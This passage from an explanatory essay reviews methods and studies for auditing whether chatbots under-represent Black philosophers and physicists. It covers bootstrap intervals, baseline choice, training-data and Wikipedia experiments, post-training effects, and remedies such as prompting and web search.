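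But suppose all 200 mentions came from four of the paraphrases, with five Black philosophers named in every answer, and the other sixteen paraphrases produced none. The auditor's sample is then closer to twenty observations than to 20,000. Choosing slightly different paraphrases could easily have halved or doubled the result.

The cluster bootstrap takes account of this by resampling whole prompts:

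1. Draw twenty prompts at random from the original twenty, with replacement, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten answers to each prompt drawn. If a prompt comes up twice, count its answers twice.
3. Calculate the Black share of the names in this new sample.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

In the example, the interval runs from 0.25% to 2.0%, six times as wide as before. The representation ratio could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 1, so the audit hasn't clearly shown that Black philosophers are under-represented.

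*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the unit resampled has to be the prompt, because resampling single answers would repeat the original mistake of treating related answers as independent. When only a total was available for 670 answers to 52 prompts, the paper calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations, which made it roughly three and a half times as wide as counting all 670 answers separately would have.

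The correction is sometimes smaller. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling the groups widened the intervals by 11–27% but didn't change the models' ranking. The size of the correction depends on how similar the answers within each group are, which an auditor can't know in advance.

For a fixed number of queries, writing more paraphrases is better than repeating each one more often, as long as the paraphrases all ask for the same thing. If the auditor in the example had sent 200 paraphrases once each, and a fifth of them had each produced five Black philosophers again, the interval would have been about 0.7% to 1.3%. That would have been good evidence of a shortfall.

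The cluster bootstrap becomes unreliable when prompts are few and events are rare, which is common in audits of small groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison on 20 test items where a standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 and one version of the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. Almost all resamples showed an effect in the same direction, but a small number contained so few rare events that they distorted the calculation.

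If no answer names a Black philosopher, every resample will also contain none, and the interval will run from zero to zero, which is far too narrow. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding one invented cluster with one success and one failure before resampling, though the method was designed for testing classifiers, not for counting names. It is simpler to treat each paraphrase as a single yes-or-no observation, recording whether any of its answers names a Black philosopher. If none of twenty paraphrases leads to an answer that names one, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of similar paraphrases would do so with the same number of runs.

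An auditor who has used only one prompt can't tell from the answers how much its wording affects them. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, suggests resampling blocks of consecutive runs, because runs close together in time may resemble each other. The resulting interval accounts for day-to-day changes, but only for that prompt.

The necessary sample size is also worth calculating before an audit starts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses a standard formula for this. An auditor would need about 2,300 independent names from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that names Black philosophers 1% of the time from one that names them 2% of the time. That is 23 lists of 100 names per chatbot, or possibly many more if the names aren't independent.

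### Six open models recommending physicists

Researchers have used many of these measures on physicists. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six open models in the first *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper, which Espín-Noboa and Méndez later built on. The models were four versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B, all released between December 2023 and July 2024.

The audit gave the models five tasks: to name the top 5 or top 100 physicists, experts in one of two fields, physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career or senior physicists, and "statistical twins" of a given person. For the last task, the given people included real physicists, but also Kamala Harris, the television character Sheldon Cooper and invented names, to test whether the models would reject a senseless request. The team sent each of the 18 prompts three times a day for 31 days and compared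 the names with 468,090 authors who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society since 1893.

The clearest imbalance was geographical. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task, a representation ratio above 1.67. If scholars were grouped only as US-based or other, the parity score would be below 0.80.

The models also favoured prominent people. On average, they recommended physicists from at least the 70th percentile for publications and citations. Almost half of Gemma's recommendations were Nobel laureates, who make up about 0.03% of academics by the paper's estimate. This gives a representation ratio of around 1,500, but Gemma refused so many requests that it named only 14 identifiable people in the audit.

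The gender results were closer to the reference population, though that population is mostly male. When asked for the top five, four of the six models listed only men. This is weaker evidence of under-representation than it seems, because each of the four listed no more than five identifiable people across all its runs. Women are 14% of authors in condensed-matter physics, so a random draw of five would be all male 47% of the time.

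Barolo and colleagues found that, averaged over all tasks, both men and women were somewhat over-represented. This is possible because the reference data also include neutral names and names that the classifier couldn't assign. Espín-Noboa and Méndez explain that some names can't be assigned because the records give only initials. The prompts asked the models for full names, which are easier to classify. If fewer of the recommended names are unclassifiable, every other category's share can rise without any change in whom the models favour. It would be safer to compare shares only among people whose gender or ethnicity the classifier could assign.

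All six models named too few people with Asian names and too many with White names. The results for Black physicists are contradictory. The main text says that most models slightly over-represented Black and Latino names compared with the reference population, but a caption in the appendix says that both groups were consistently under-represented in most tasks and models.

The averages may explain part of the contradiction. Ten of the 18 prompts were requests for twins, six of them twins of politicians, television characters or invented people. Models often matched the reference person's apparent background. For instance, some named women of colour when asked for physicists like Kamala Harris. Such answers raise the average for small groups but reveal little about how models answer an ordinary request for leading physicists. The classifier also classified only 63% of the Black scholars in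 a test sample as Black. That wouldn't change the representation ratio if it missed the same proportion in the recommendations and the reference data, but nobody has checked whether it did. The audit therefore doesn't settle whether these models under-represent Black physicists.

The repeated runs add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Mixtral gave the same names every time it received the same prompt, so its 93 runs of each prompt provide no more evidence than one run. Llama 3.1 70B varied the most, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.30 even though the temperature was set to 0. It named 1,047 different identifiable people, compared with 218 for Mixtral.

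Newer models' answers still differ from the population. Espín-Noboa and Méndez put the same kinds of question to 22 models between October 2025 and January 2026, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4, but not the current generation. Parity ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 for gender and from 0.54 to 0.72 for ethnicity, but only from 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers divided physicists into four levels by number of citations. The models' skew towards famous people was therefore larger than their gender or ethnic skew, although scores based on different categories are only roughly comparable.

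### Why another study found no gap

*Who Gets Recommended?*, the study that found no significant difference by gender, race or country, seems to contradict these results. Its researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for papers, and also for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, such as machine learning and natural language processing. They asked three times, at different hours. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer white scholars than expected and slightly more Asian and Latino ones, which is the opposite direction from the differences in physics.

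The findings most likely differ because the studies used different baselines. Barolo and colleagues compared the recommendations with everyone who had published in certain journals, while the other team compared them with 50 eminent scholars per field, chosen by citations and then by hand. To use invented numbers, if people with Asian names make up 40% of all authors in a field, 20% of the most eminent and 25% of a chatbot's list, the representation ratio is 0.63 against the first baseline and 1.25 against the second. The same list could therefore produce both findings. The second team also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false. If they applied this rule to the works that models listed beside scholars' names, it would have removed some less prominent people and brought the lists closer to the eminent baseline.

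Sample size is a problem even if the baseline is right. With 50 names on each side, a test would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a difference as large as 30% against 50%, roughly the American gap in physics. Detection is even harder for a small group. If one of the 50 eminent scholars were Black and none of the 50 recommended scholars were, the difference would not be significant under any reasonable test. The researchers acknowledge that 50 is a small sample, but they still say they "reject" the hypotheses that models favour men, white scholars and developed countries, when their results only fail to support them. Their methods for inferring race also gave conflicting results, and one performed poorly in their own checks.

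The task matters too, but we can't tell how much from these studies. Physics has records going back to 1893, while many leading figures in machine learning are still working. Even within the physics audit, three of the models named too few Asian physicists overall but often gave Asian names when asked for only five experts. The two studies also tested different models, so an apparent difference between fields could be a difference between Llama and GPT-4o.

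An auditor could test the baseline explanation without querying a chatbot, using the data Espín-Noboa and Méndez have published. They could compare the recommended physicists first with all authors and then with only the most cited. If the shortfall of Asian names disappeared in the second comparison, the choice of baseline would be enough to explain why the two studies disagree about Asian scholars.

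## Testing whether the training data caused the gap

An audit can show that a chatbot names too few Black philosophers without showing why. The model may have learned too little about them, or it may have learned enough and still name other people. To tell these apart, an auditor can ask for a profile of each person on the roster, and then for several lists on which that person could reasonably appear. Charles Mills, for example, could appear on lists of political philosophers, critics of Rawls and philosophers of race. Web search should be off, and each request needs a separate chat because a profile request puts the name into the conversation.

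| Profile | Lists | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names the person | No omission for this person | Whether the lists describe them accurately |
| Correct | Leaves them out | The way the model chooses names | The same lists from the model before post-training |
| Wrong or missing | Leaves them out | Missing knowledge, or knowledge the model can't recall | Multiple-choice questions, and the profile again with reasoning on |
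| Wrong or missing | Names the person | The model has learned the name but little else | Whether the name refers to someone else |

The auditor should do the same for a comparison list. In an invented example, both lists have 158 people, and the model recognizes 110 on the roster and 130 on the comparison list. It names 12 of the 110 and 26 of the 130 at least once. The roster therefore has 46% as many named people as the comparison list. That ratio is the product of 0.85 for recognition (110/130) and 0.55 for mention among the recognized (10.9% against 20%), so most of the shortfall arises after recognition.

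That finding wouldn't clear the training data, because the amount of text about each person can also affect which names the model chooses.

Failed recognition also doesn't prove that a model never stored the information, since models store many facts that they can't recall. Letting the model reason before answering helps to distinguish facts it can't recall from facts it never stored. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't stored. If a model gives a correct profile of Amo only with reasoning on, it had probably stored the information.

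Asking a model how well it knows someone is a poor substitute for testing it. Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two people or things they knew more about. The answers matched how widely other models recognized a name much better than they matched each model's own performance.

### Which physicists models recognize

*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) applied the recognition half of this diagnosis to 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each physicist's name and asked for research areas, affiliations, collaborators and major contributions, or the answer "Not recognized". They ran each prompt five times and checked the resulting profiles against records.

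They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once:

Pr(recognized) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁·group + β₂·impact + β₃·career stage))

Impact here means citations and publications. If β₁ isn't zero, the model recognizes one group more often than another with the same impact and career stage. The table shows the estimated chances of recognition after these controls, and the chance of having a Wikipedia page.

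| Physicists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.52% | 0.59% | 0.45% | 1.12% |
| Men | 2.34% | 1.16% | 0.69% | 1.07% |
| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |
| Latin America | 1.21% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |

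All three models recognized men more often than women with similar records, while Wikipedia showed no significant gender gap (p = 0.57). Before controlling for impact and career stage, Claude recognized 2.8% of men and 0.8% of women. Differences in impact and career stage account for about 60% of that gap.

Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models amplify gender disparities relative to Wikipedia, so the presence or absence of Wikipedia pages can't explain the models' remaining gender gap. The gap must come from something else, such as longer articles about men, more text about men on other sites, or a measurement error.

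The regional pattern is different because Wikipedia also has a regional gap. After the controls, Claude was 3.6 times as likely to recognize a physicist in North America as one in Africa, Gemini 2.7 times and GPT-4o 2.8 times. A physicist in North America was 3.0 times as likely to have a Wikipedia page as one in Africa. The models' regional gaps are therefore roughly the same size as Wikipedia's, and not clearly larger.

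Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71% of men and 57% of women. As a ratio, this gap is smaller than in the full sample, but it is much larger in percentage points. GPT-4o also recognized men more often than women among highly cited authors in education, social science and health sciences. But the confidence intervals overlap in all three fields, so this is weak evidence that the gap extends beyond physics.

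The measurement may have created part of these gaps. The prompt gave only a name, so physicists who share a name with many other people were harder to identify. This probably affects some Asian countries more than others. The check also compared the spelling of names, which can penalize people whose names have several transliterations.

A smaller test in the appendix reversed the task, giving a model facts about a physicist and asking for the name. Given the field and affiliations, the model named 26% of the women and 27% of the men. With publications added, it named 47% of the women and 42% of the men. The intervals for women are wide, but this test shows no sign of the male advantage.

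### Fifty-three new Wikipedia pages

Even after the controls, physicists with a Wikipedia page were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to get a correct profile, depending on the model. Fame could lead to both a page and a correct profile, so this doesn't show that the page helped. To get better evidence about the cause, Liu and colleagues used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a possible cause and not others.

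They found 53 physicists whose pages appeared between October 2023 and April 2024, which they give as the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5. A model's training text ends at its cutoff, so only Claude 3.5 could have learned from these pages. They estimated that having a page raised the chance of recognition by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37), which is equivalent to about 14 of the 53 physicists.

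The comparison was with similar physicists, whom they weighted to make them more similar still. The method first estimates each person's chance p of gaining a page, presumably from impact and career stage. Each physicist who didn't gain one then counts p/(1 − p) times. Someone with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person, and someone with an 80% chance counts as four. The effect is

(share of page-gainers recognized) − (weighted share of peers recognized)

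The paper's formula applies the weights to the page-gainers instead of the peers, which is presumably a misprint. The paper also doesn't give the number of peers.

Weighting can remove differences in citations, publications and career stage, as long as some of the peers resemble the page-gainers, but it can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as press coverage. Volunteers often write a page when someone wins a prize, publishes a popular book or dies, and these events also produce news stories. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of the page-gainers and 10% of the peers had a burst of press coverage, and that such coverage raises recognition by 40 points. The coverage alone would produce a 20-point difference, leaving only seven points that Wikipedia could explain.

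This overlap between sources is common. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia, notes that the information in the edits also appeared in trade publications and press releases. It argues that Wikipedia still matters because developers give it extra weight and the other sources reinforce it. If so, a page on a philosopher might have less effect when nobody else writes about them.

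Claude 3.5 also differed from Claude 3 in more ways than its cutoff. Li and Shi found that recognition of established groups, including people who were famous long before any model's cutoff, rose by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points a year across models with later cutoffs, which would be 5 to 15 points over six months. A uniform improvement would cancel out if Liu and colleagues compared both groups on the same model. But a better model improves recognition most for people who were already close to being recognized, and a physicist who is about to get a Wikipedia page is probably close.

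The most useful missing figures are Claude 3's recognition rates for each group. As an invented example, suppose Claude 3 recognized 30% of the page-gainers and 10% of the peers, and Claude 3.5 recognized 57% and 30%. The gap between the groups would be 27 points in the newer model, but 20 of those points would have existed before the pages did. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one, a method called difference-in-differences, would leave seven points. Readers can't do this calculation for the real groups because the paper's formula uses only one outcome per person.

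Li and Shi made this kind of comparison for engineers whose names first appeared online in the author list of a technical report. Models with cutoffs before the DeepSeek-V3 report recognized 1% of its authors, and later models recognized 12%. Recognition of the comparison groups rose by 35 points between the same two sets of models, so the difference-in-differences was −24 points. Li and Shi conclude that being in the training text isn't enough for recognition. That is plausible for a name in a long author list, but it may not hold for an encyclopedia article about one person, which is a very different kind of document. A twelvefold rise is also hardly evidence that the report had no effect, and a group that starts near zero is hard to compare in percentage points with one that starts much higher.

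The sample of 53 is small, but the interval is well above zero, so the unmeasured differences are a more serious problem than chance. The sample is too small to show whether a page helps women as much as men, or African physicists as much as American ones.

Even if the estimate is correct, it explains little of the regional gap. North American physicists are 1.08 percentage points more likely than African ones to have a page. If having a page raises the chance of recognition by 27 points, this difference accounts for about 0.3 points of the 2.4-point gap in Claude's recognition rates. Older and longer pages might have larger effects than new ones, but even if every page guaranteed recognition, the difference would account for less than half of the gap.

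### Counting, removing and adding documents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using open models, whose developers publish the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 5,000 people from Wikidata in the full 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models. They chose the 200 people with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, then asked the models which person in every pair was more popular.

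The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of mentions, but leaving out everyone in the middle makes such a correlation look stronger. The correlation was 0.60 within the 200 most-mentioned philosophers and only 0.14 within the 200 least-mentioned. Mention counts might therefore help explain why a model ranks Rawls above Mills but do little to explain how it ranks two obscure philosophers.

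Mozafari and colleagues say that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than real-world popularity. But Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.82 with mentions in that text, and the paper doesn't report how closely the models' rankings matched page views. A count of mentions shows how often a person appears in the training text, but people who are written about more also differ in other ways.

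A stronger test is to change the training text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2 in *Rewriting History*, starting from versions its developers had saved partway through training. They picked facts, such as the capital of France, that the model learned in a particular stretch of training. They then replaced the relevant documents in that stretch and repeated the training.

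Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", lowered accuracy, but the models still did 31 to 67 percentage points better than always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, though this changed 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, which is good evidence that the replaced documents caused the learning. Moving relevant documents earlier in training also made the model learn the facts sooner.

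*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result with Persian text. Removing only the sentences that contained both a fact's subject and its answer was not enough. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered one measure of recall from 30.1% to 24.4%, close to the original English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. To find out what a model would know about Mills without web pages about him, researchers would probably have to remove every passage that names him, not just those that call him a philosopher.

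These experiments used small models. Nadkarni and colleagues also retrained for only 150 or 500 steps at a time, so they didn't show whether the effects last until the end of training. They repeated each run several times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of sources, using two tests of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to their opposites. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions, so whether Reddit appeared to increase or reduce racial bias depended on the test.

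### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show at which stage names disappear. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of models. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of initial training, and later stages, including post-training, changed it only slightly. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during initial training, but their results don't establish this, because ordinary post-training can leave stereotypes in place even if post-training designed to remove them would work.

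Post-training has a much larger effect on variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, using Olmo 3 models at different stages and 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to stories. After full post-training, a version trained to reason kept 38% of the original variety and an ordinary chat version kept 34%. Versions whose post-training used only reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference training, kept 93%.

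The choice of examples seems to matter as much as the method. The reasoning version lost 62% of the variety when it learned from example answers written by two other models. The chat version, whose examples came from more sources, lost only 38% at the same stage, but it lost another 23 points in preference training. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, so not all of the loss was harmful. Karouzos and colleagues did not ask the models for lists of people.

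The results on stereotypes and variety are compatible, because post-training might leave a model's associations mostly intact while making it give the most typical answer more often. Comparing lists of philosophers generated by the published Olmo versions would be a fairly easy way to check this.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the result depends on the model or on the post-training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, addresses this with two open models and two sets of post-training data. Training each model on each set shows whether a bias comes from the model or the data. The same design would work for testing why chatbots omit certain philosophers.

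A direct test could combine these methods. Researchers could choose 40 little-known philosophers and randomly select 20. They would add the same number of new documents about each of the 20 to one copy of an open model's training text, and an equal amount of unrelated text to another copy. They would repeat the training several times with each version, post-train all the resulting models in the same way, and ask for profiles and lists at each stage. Because the selection is random, a prize or an obituary couldn't easily explain a difference between the two groups of philosophers. If the selected 20 appeared in lists before post-training but not afterwards, post-training would be the likely cause. None of the experiments described here used this method to test who appears in lists.

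### From physicists to Black philosophers

The general method transfers well to philosophers, because an auditor can request their profiles from a chatbot, check them, and compare the profiles of people with similar careers. The basic mechanism probably transfers too, because removing documents affected many kinds of facts, and there is no obvious reason why a model would learn about philosophers differently.

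The size of the gaps among physicists can't be applied to Black philosophers. Liu and colleagues didn't test race, and their regions are a poor substitute because they show only where a physicist works. Mills and Appiah spent most of their careers in North America, so the low rate for Africa doesn't apply to them. That rate is more relevant to philosophers at African universities, but the gap could differ by field, as Kalhor and Mashhadi found for models' recall of scholars' coauthors.

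The physics study's method would need changes to work for philosophers. Its fact-check partly used collaborators, but many philosophers write alone. Its measure of impact used citations and publications from a database that may miss books. Career stage is of little use for classifying Amo, who died in the eighteenth century. An auditor could instead check chatbots' answers about major works and central arguments, and compare historical figures by period and by how much has been written about them.

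Repeating the Wikipedia experiment would also be difficult. Few of the 158 people on the BlackList are likely to gain a page between two training cutoffs, and those who do may have just died or won a prize. Editors who already plan to write pages for a group of philosophers could write them in random order, and researchers could compare the philosophers who had pages before a training cutoff with those who didn't yet.

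The physics results are also from models released in 2024. Li and Shi tested a newer and larger set of models. They found that men's advantage in recognition was significant among computer science faculty but not in two smaller groups of researchers, where it was 2.5 and 5.5 points. That comparison didn't cover race either.

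## Changing the answers and checking the result

Someone who wants a chatbot to mention more Black philosophers can try to change what people publish about them, what the model learns from, how developers train it to answer, what it looks up, or what the user asks. These changes differ in who can make them and how soon they could affect the chatbot's answers.

| What changes | Who can change it | When the answers could change |
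|---|---|---|
| The public record | Anyone who can write, edit or publish | Within days if the chatbot searches the web, otherwise when a developer releases a model trained on the new text |
| The training corpus | The developer, with text from archives and publishers | With the next newly trained model |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone with an open model | With the next update |
| Retrieval | The developer, or a company that builds on the developer's model | At once |
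| The prompt | Any user | At once |

The best choice depends on why a model omits a name. If it can describe Charles Mills but never lists him, a more specific prompt may be enough. If it has learned nothing about Khondlo Mtshali, a prompt won't help unless the chatbot can also look him up.

### Editing the public record

In 2023 the team behind Project Vox, the Duke University project on neglected philosophers, began meeting regularly to edit Wikipedia. Their biggest change was to add an info box, the panel of basic facts beside an article, to the entry of every philosopher the project covers. Many of these panels identify the person as a philosopher, though the team gave Margaret Cavendish and Sor Juana de la Cruz the version for writers. They also removed sexist language. The opening paragraph on Émilie du Châtelet used to emphasize that she died soon after giving birth, and the editors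 moved this to the section on her life. They updated entries in several languages where they could.

One of the team's longer-term aims was to improve chatbot answers, but they don't report testing any chatbots. Because they edited existing articles, I expect the edits to affect how a model describes du Châtelet more than whether it names her unprompted. The choice of info box could still affect lists of philosophers, because a program that compiles them from info boxes might find du Châtelet and miss Cavendish.

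Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded Women in Red in 2015 to write missing Wikipedia articles about women. The name refers to the red links that mark articles nobody has written yet. By December 2016, its members had compiled 150 lists of women without articles and added more than 45,000 articles, but women's share of English Wikipedia biographies had risen only from 15% to 16.8%. Members created about 175,000 articles in the project's first five years.

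Black philosophers are a much smaller group to cover. One volunteer, Jess Wade, has written more than 1,750 Wikipedia articles about women and minorities in science and engineering, eleven times the number of people on the BlackList. Sources are the harder problem, because someone may first have to publish a review or a specialist encyclopedia entry that a Wikipedia article can cite.

Nobody appears to have measured what either project did to a model's answers. The closest evidence is the study of 53 physicists who gained Wikipedia pages, and it can't separate the effect of a page from the effect of other publicity.

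### Changing the corpus and the training

A developer could add digitized archives and African journals to the corpus, or repeat its existing documents about neglected philosophers. The experiments that removed documents from training text suggest that adding some would help a model learn about the people in them. It is unclear whether this would also put those people on lists, and the invented corpus of a hundred philosophers shows why the result might be hard to control. In that corpus, 18 people from one group shared 10% of the mentions equally, while ten leading names had 5% each. Suppose each document mentions only one philosopher, and the developer repeats every document about those 18.

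| Times each of the group's documents appears | Group's share if names follow mentions | If names follow the square of mentions | If the model lists the ten most likely names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 34% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 67% | 100% |

If the model always gives the ten most likely names, using the documents two or even five times seems to have no effect. At nine times, the 18 become as likely as the leading names, and at ten times they fill all ten places. Real philosophers differ in prominence, so the change would be more gradual, and a model probably learns less from a repeated document than from a new one. But a developer who sees no effect from a small correction could easily make the next one far too large.

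Post-training can also change answers without a new corpus. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested two ways to make a model answer survey questions as members of a particular group would. One was OpinionGPT, a model trained on Reddit text by people in the group, and the other was a prompt telling the model to take on a persona from the group. OpinionGPT came closer than an unsteered model to the real answers for every group, while the persona prompts helped only in some cases.

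OpinionGPT still did worse for people from the Middle East and for older people, possibly because the Reddit data represented them poorly. It also often exaggerated how much members of a group disagreed, whereas persona prompts made them too alike. The results are reasonable evidence that training on a group's writing can shift a model's answers, but giving survey opinions is very different from naming people. A model trained on text by Black philosophers might imitate their views without naming more Black philosophers.

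A developer can also have the model criticize its own draft. In 2023 Lahoti and colleagues had a model write several critiques of an answer's diversity, revise the answer and vote on the revisions. They reported that this improved the range of people in the answers more than the other prompting methods they tried. A developer could run these steps for every answer, which would make each one slower and more expensive, or use the revised answers as training examples.

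*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) used the same team's dataset to test prompts in several languages. It collected thirty names of people in various professions for each prompting method. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the study calculated how evenly the names were spread. The paper reports that multilingual prompting produced more diverse names than competing methods. That fits the unusual names Goethals and Rhue got in Urdu and Arabic. However, an invented person raises the evenness score as much as a real one, so an auditor would have to check separately whether the people named are real.

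### Chatbots built on Black history

A few developers have built chatbots about Black history and culture. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark* (2025) describes two of them. Latimer covers the history and culture of Black and Brown communities. ChatBlackGPT focuses on Black history and culture and, according to the paper, set a precedent for community-driven design.

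The paper calls Latimer a model trained to represent these communities accurately. In a press release, however, Latimer says its system searches its own database and is built on a general model, which at the time was OpenAI's. A search can supply missing facts immediately, but the underlying model still writes the answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the user presumably gets something close to an ordinary ChatGPT answer.

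Such a database could over-represent Black philosophers, compared with almost any reference population, when a user asks it to "Name 10 philosophers". I don't think that is a fault in a specialized product, since people choose it for that reason, just as readers of an encyclopedia of African philosophy don't expect an entry on Hume. The database should be judged mainly by whether it describes people correctly and includes those whom general chatbots miss.

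There is little independent evidence on this. Morgan State University's *Morgan’s Center for Equitable AI and Machine Learning Systems to Test Efficacy* announced a test of Latimer in collaboration with the company, so the test would be only partly independent. Its results seem hard to find, though some may exist. An auditor could show what the database adds by giving Latimer and the general model it is built on the same prompts on the same day.

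### Asking for different names

*Whose Name Comes Up? II* is the fullest test of what users can do themselves. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested three changes a user could make: more randomness, explicit instructions about whom to include, and web search. They sent 20 models the same requests for physicists twice a day from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. They had already queried two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, over ten days in October. If an answer was unusable, they repeated the request up to twice. They counted a name as accurate if it matched an author in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS).

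Choosing another model made some difference. The share of accurate names ranged from 63% for one Qwen model to 93% for one DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek models also had the best parity for gender and ethnicity. Larger models didn't have better parity than smaller ones. Models that reason before answering were more accurate on average but produced a usable list less often.

A chatbot could name a real person who didn't fit the request. When the request was for early-career physicists, only 15% of the names met the audit's definition of at most ten years of publishing. When the request was for senior physicists, 80% of the names met the definition of senior. A student who asks for young Black philosophers might therefore get mostly established ones.

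Espín-Noboa and Méndez raised the temperature from 0 to 2 in seven steps to make the answers more random. Most models then repeated fewer names between answers, produced fewer usable lists and got more names wrong. Their diversity and parity scores hardly changed, apparently because the models were swapping one physicist for another from the same groups. But a group as small as Black physicists has very little effect on these scores, so a modest gain or loss for them could have gone unnoticed.

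Explicit instructions had a larger effect. The researchers tested them only on requests for 100 physicists. Some prompts asked for equal numbers from each gender or ethnic group, some for members of one group only, some for physicists with more or fewer than 1,000 citations, and one simply for a diverse list. Asking for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity made the lists more diverse in that respect but had little effect on other kinds of diversity. Asking for a diverse list reliably improved only the gender mix. Someone who wants a list to include Black philosophers should therefore probably ask for them specifically.

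But the instructions also made the lists less accurate. Accuracy was lowest when the prompt asked only for women, only for Black physicists or only for little-cited physicists. Asking only for men reduced accuracy only slightly. Among the prompts about ethnicity, the one for Black physicists reduced accuracy the most.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez interpret the drop in accuracy for Black physicists as a sign that models made up more names. That is probably part of the explanation, but a name also counts as inaccurate if it belongs to a real physicist who published only in other journals, or only after the APS records end in 2020. The length of the list may matter too. A request for 100 of the 141 Black philosophers whom Botts and colleagues found in American programmes would include many people a model can't reliably name, while a request for ten would require only 7% of the group. Accuracy might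 drop much less for short lists, but the audit didn't test that.

The prompts asked for physicists with "perceived" Black names, and some models refused outright. Several refusals included the objection that guessing race from a name is stereotyping. The objection is fair, but most users wouldn't phrase a request that way, so the refusal rates may not apply to users who simply ask for Black physicists.

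The prompt is still a weak remedy for the original problem because it helps only people who already know that somebody is missing. A student who has never heard of an African philosopher will type "Name 10 philosophers" and have no reason to ask again.

### What web search changed

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on the two Gemini models, so their findings may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or newer versions of Gemini. They write in the abstract that search mainly improved technical quality and reduced both diversity and parity, but their detailed results support only the claim that it reduced diversity.

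| | The abstract | The detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Fell | Fell for gender and ethnicity |
| Parity | Fell | Mostly stable across tasks, but fell for lists of 100 |
| Technical quality | Improved | Usable lists became less common in most tasks, and accuracy barely changed |

Diversity can fall while parity stays the same, because a list with too few women can be as far from the reference population as one with too many. The fall in diversity is therefore the safer finding, and would be expected if search engines mostly return pages about already prominent physicists.

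Combining web search with an instruction about diversity gave better diversity and parity than search alone, but the gains were smaller than with the instruction alone, and more accuracy was lost. For requests restricted to Black physicists, adding search led to more repeated names and fewer accurate ones. This is discouraging because search might have helped most with people the model has little information about.

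None of the three changes improved both accuracy and parity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez think the conflict between the two is built into the setup they tested and that changing prompts and settings can't resolve it. They recommend that developers separate finding candidates, matching each name to a record and tracking the evidence.

For philosophers, a program could collect fifty candidates, check each one in PhilPapers or a library catalogue, and then choose ten by a criterion the user can see. The audit didn't test such a system. It should produce fewer invented names, since somebody who doesn't exist is unlikely to have a record, but it would also discard real philosophers who are missing from the databases. The developer would need to check whether it discards Black philosophers more often than others.

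### When a correction goes too far

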